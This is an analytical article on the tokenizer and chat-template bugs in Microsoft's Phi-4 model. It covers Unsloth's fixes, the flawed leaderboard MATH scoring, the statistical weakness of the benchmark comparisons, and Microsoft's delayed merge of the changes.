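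Windows Report's *Microsoft's latest Phi-4 is plagued by at least 4 bugs* said the bugs had reduced accuracy by about 5 to 10%, and credited the discovery to Unsloth's Reddit posts. Han's surviving account mentions "some drop in accuracy" without giving a number, and no published test supports the range. The Windows Report headline also said the bugs dramatically slowed the model down, which Unsloth had not claimed.

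### The leaderboard comparison

Readers who looked up the scores found a confusing picture. The leaderboard had three relevant entries: Microsoft's official upload, Unsloth's corrected one, and a copy of Phi-4 from a user called NyxKrage. NyxKrage's copy kept Microsoft's original token settings. So did the official upload at that time, whichever revision the leaderboard tested, because Microsoft had not yet merged any fixes. This is how the entries compared in January 2025, with the chat-template settings and most of the scores as Han and his readers described them:

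| Upload | Token settings | Weight matrices | Chat template used | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NyxKrage/Microsoft_Phi-4 | Original | Merged | No | Higher than the other two | Very low |
| microsoft/phi-4 | Original | Merged | Yes | 12.31% | Higher |
| unsloth/phi-4 | Corrected | Split | Yes | About 20% | Higher |

One reader, who thought the original and fixed models both scored just over 12.3%, pointed out that Microsoft had published a MATH score of 80.4. The reader argued that either Microsoft had made huge mistakes or Unsloth had failed to run the model correctly. Han replied that 12.31% was the score for Microsoft's version (he wrote "Phi-3", apparently by mistake) and that the fixes raised it to 20%. He didn't know why both scores were so low.

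Another reader pointed out that the official and fixed uploads did better than NyxKrage's on IFEval and on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, but much worse on MATH, GPQA and MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. Han said this had puzzled him too. He noted that Microsoft's own upload also did badly on MATH, so his changes could not be the cause. His two suggested explanations were that NyxKrage's entry had run without a chat template and that the leaderboard required answers in an exact form.

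A later copy of a leaderboard row supports the first explanation. OSS Report's *phi 4* lists these scores for microsoft/phi-4:

| Average | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.4 | 5.9 | 52.4 | 31.6 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 47.6 |

OSS Report gives neither the model revision nor the chat-template setting. However, Microsoft had published an IFEval score of 63.0, and Han described a collapse to 5.9 for the run without a template. This row is therefore probably not the official entry he compared with his own in January.

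### Why the MATH scores were so low

The leaderboard used only the 1,324 problems in the hardest of MATH's five levels. Their difficulty explains part of the gap but not most of it, since Epoch AI's *Phi-4* reports that the model scored 65% on the same level.

The scoring explains much more. The software showed the model a few solved examples, then a new problem. The reply had to contain "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." A model that put the right number in a box, as mathematicians often do, got no credit. When ChuckMcSneed asked about another model's poor result in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the leaderboard's staff confirmed that they did not count correct answers in the wrong format. They had noticed that models with a lot of instruction training tended to lose the ability to copy a format from examples.

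This would also explain why Phi-4 did better on MATH without its chat template. The template marks the reply as the assistant's, which made the model more likely to answer in the style of its chat training and less likely to continue the pattern of the examples, including the closing sentence. The template helps on IFEval because that benchmark tests whether the model follows instructions.

Hugging Face called its old MATH evaluation broken in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (14 February 2025). It replaced the scoring code and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. The average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points, and the scores of DeepSeek's models nearly tripled because the old code could not read boxed answers. The 31.6 in OSS Report's row may come from either scoring method.

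Han's claimed gain on MATH is too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems. He reported a rise from 12.31%, or 163 correct answers out of 1,324, to 20%, or about 265. That gap is nearly 8 points, and the sampling error of the difference is about 1.4. But with this scoring, the extra 100 or so correct answers could have come from better mathematics or just better formatting.

### What the comparison cannot separate

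Unsloth's *phi-4* shows that the fixed upload was in Llama's format, so it differed from Microsoft's in its weight matrices as well as its token settings. Han had submitted it partly to check that the conversion had not changed the model, but one entry can't test both the conversion and the fixes. If its scores match the original's, the conversion probably worked but the fixes didn't affect the scores. If they differ, either change could be responsible. Han's direct checks of the weights and activations suggest that the conversion changed very little, but a clean test of the fixes would have used Microsoft's own weights and changed one token setting at a time.

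Most of the leaderboard's tests could not detect the EOS fault because the model writes nothing in them. BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, according to Hugging Face's list of tasks and measures. The software compares the probabilities of the listed options, as in Microsoft's own early MMLU tests. Only IFEval and MATH involve written replies. The template fault should not have mattered either if the software switched the generation prompt on, as it normally does for a question.

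This makes one of Unsloth's results hard to explain. Unsloth reported that its 4-bit version of Phi-4, which keeps some layers at 16 bits, scored nearly as high as its 16-bit version and well above Microsoft's 16-bit upload, especially on MMLU. Rounding the weights should not add to a model's knowledge, and none of the three token fixes should change scores on a test of this kind. The models may have received differently formatted prompts.

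One sceptical reader wrote that you could probably blow on your graphics card and get a similar change in performance. Another took this to mean that the gain was about as small as the effect of moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights. Han admitted that the scores were "not super convincing" and cited his record of fixing other models, including eight bugs in Gemma. That record is a good reason to take his diagnosis seriously, but it does not show how much the Phi-4 fixes raised accuracy. Hugging Face also warned that scores vary slightly with batch size because of padding, so small differences between entries can come from the test procedure.

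### Ravenwolf's test

The AI engineer Wolfram Ravenwolf compared three versions of Phi-4 in *LLM Comparison/Test*. The test was the computer science part of MMLU-Pro, which has 410 questions with ten options each. Unlike the leaderboard, Ravenwolf's setup had the model write out a reply, from which the software extracted the chosen option. Each version took the test twice:

| Version | Program | Correct answers | Prompt tokens per run | Tokens written |
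|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | TabbyAPI | 272 and 271 | 635,081 | 113,358 and 113,384 |
| Unsloth | TabbyAPI | 274 and 273 | 635,081 | 113,731 and 113,712 |
| Unsloth GGUF | llama.cpp | 278 and 278 | 639,591 | 133,610 and 133,610 |

Unsloth's standard version beat Microsoft's by two questions, or half a percentage point. The GGUF version was ahead of Microsoft's by six or seven. For a model that answers about two-thirds of the questions correctly, the sampling error of a score is

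√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points, which is between nine and ten questions. The second run hardly reduces this error, because it used the same questions and produced nearly the same answers.

Since all three versions answered the same questions, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than the individual scores. Its precision depends on how often one version was right and another wrong, which Ravenwolf didn't report. If, for example, the GGUF version got 16 questions right that Microsoft's got wrong, and the reverse happened ten times, the lead would be six questions, with a sampling error of √26, or about five. Ravenwolf called the differences minimal and said that only further testing could show whether the GGUF result was a trend or random variation.

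The token counts are another reason to doubt the GGUF result. The prompts in that run were longer by 4,510 tokens, exactly 11 for each of the 410 questions, and the model wrote 18% more text. The prompts were therefore different in some way, which may have helped the model more than any of the fixes did.

The stopping fault seems never to have appeared in the two versions that ran in TabbyAPI. Microsoft's version wrote about 350 fewer tokens than Unsloth's over the whole test, whereas it would have written more if it had kept going after its answers. TabbyAPI may have taken its stop tokens from the generation settings, where Microsoft had listed both end markers from the start.

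Even if the fault had appeared, this test could easily have missed it, because software that extracts the chosen option usually ignores any text after that option. The software failed to find an answer only three times in each run, for both Microsoft's version and Unsloth's standard one. A better test of the EOS repair would count how many replies stop in the right place.

### Microsoft's review

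Microsoft's representative gugarosa opened a pull request (a proposal to change the files) titled *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*. Han commented that he hoped the fixes were "all correct" and offered to help. gugarosa thanked him, called his blog post really helpful, and said Microsoft was running extra tests to make sure the model lost no capability.

A user called jonatbullpointdotorg worried that if Microsoft had trained Phi-4 with one token for both the beginning and the end of a sequence, changing it afterward could disrupt the model. The user listed premature stopping, incoherent text and "misaligned embeddings" as possible results, and asked whether Han's better scores would have revealed such problems.

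Changing the EOS setting doesn't alter any number in the network, so the fear about embeddings, the lists of learned values that represent the tokens, was unfounded. The model gives the same probabilities to the same text as before. The worry about stopping was more reasonable, because a wrong setting can end a reply too early or too late.

In the last edit to the reply, on 15 January, gugarosa agreed that this was one of the points Microsoft was testing and said it was why the merge was taking time. As far as gugarosa knew, Microsoft had fine-tuned the model with `im_end`. But Phi-4's pretraining had also used `endoftext`, which gugarosa warned could cause the problems the user described.

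Microsoft merged the change without posting any test results in the discussion. The warning turned out to be right. In *Intermittent nonsensical output*, a user asked the updated model for the capital of France. It answered correctly, then opened a new user turn by itself and wrote a physics problem in Hindi about an oscillator. The user found that the problem seemed to go away when both end tokens were back in the generation settings. Microsoft proposed this repair in July 2026.

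Microsoft's extra tests evidently missed this case. A benchmark with long answers might not reveal it, since Phi-4 uses `endoftext` mostly after short ones.

### The merge

The merge happened in early February 2025, probably within a day or so of the 4th. Around that date, gugarosa opened a second pull request with the same title, number 36 on the model's page, and closed it without merging. Number 37, a user's complaint, already links to the merged change.

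These are the settings before and after the merge:

| File | Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| special_tokens_map.json | Beginning of sequence | `endoftext` | `endoftext` |
| special_tokens_map.json | End of sequence | `endoftext` | `im_end` |
| special_tokens_map.json | Padding | `endoftext` | `dummy_85` |
| generation_config.json | Stop tokens | 100257 and 100265 | 100265 |
| generation_config.json | Padding | Not set | 100349 |
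| Chat template | Generation prompt | Always added after a question | Added only when switched on |

Microsoft corrected the tokenizer settings, the generation settings and the template. It did not retrain Phi-4 or change its learned weights.

The abandoned second request did not change generation_config.json, where Microsoft still listed both end tokens. The request that Microsoft merged left only `im_end` in that file. If Microsoft had merged the second request instead, software that reads its stop tokens from this file would have kept stopping at either token, and the Paris answer would probably have ended where it should.

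### Copies already in circulation

A user who has since deleted their account made the complaint in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*. The user thanked Microsoft for including the fixes but objected that it had taken almost a month, "an eternity in LLMs". Unsloth had publicised the faults widely within days of the release. By the time Microsoft included the fixes, many people had downloaded a faulty version they would probably never update. gugarosa closed the discussion without a reply.

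The user had a point about the copies, since Microsoft's correction could not fix files already on people's computers. But Microsoft had a good reason to test before merging. The trouble with `endoftext` suggests that it needed better tests more than a faster decision. It could have posted a warning on the model's page in January and merged the changes later.

Some people who maintained their own copies had updated them before Microsoft merged the fixes. The day after the merge, eleius asked in *Update* whether a GGUF version needed updating. Its maker had already included all of Unsloth's changes except the one to the padding token, which as far as the maker knew mattered only for training. The file history in Protect AI's *mlx-community / phi-4-4bit* (2025) shows that a 4-bit copy for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, received a new special_tokens_map.json on 12 January, two days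 after Unsloth's post. The timing suggests that this was the same correction, though the history doesn't describe the change.

Others adopted the fixes only when someone asked. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user pointed the maker of an "abliterated" Phi-4 (altered to seldom refuse requests) to Microsoft's merged change. The maker updated the model but had not yet had a chance to test the fix.
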